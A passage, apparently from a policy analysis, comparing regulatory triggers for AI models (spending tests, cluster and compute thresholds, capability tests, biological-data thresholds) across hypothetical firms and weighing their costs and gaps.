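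In the first three cases, a test based on research spending picks out the frontier lab but not the startup or the cloud firm, so it would be a sensible basis for company-wide duties such as keeping a compute log. It would be a poor way to decide which of the lab's models to test, since the lab might train dozens in a year.

The cluster threshold misclassifies both large companies if its purpose is to find dangerous models, but it may still be worth having. The cloud firm could start renting out its chips for training next month, and a regulator that already knew about the site could require the firm to record who uses them. The firm would not need to test anything, because it has no models of its own.

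For the startup, a notice and a short round of tests might take a few weeks of work. A rule that delayed every model above 10^25 FLOP by six months could put the company out of business for no benefit.

Only the last two triggers in the table pick out the biological model, and neither does so reliably. A capability test works only if somebody thinks to run it, and the lower threshold for biological data works only if the company reports its own training run.
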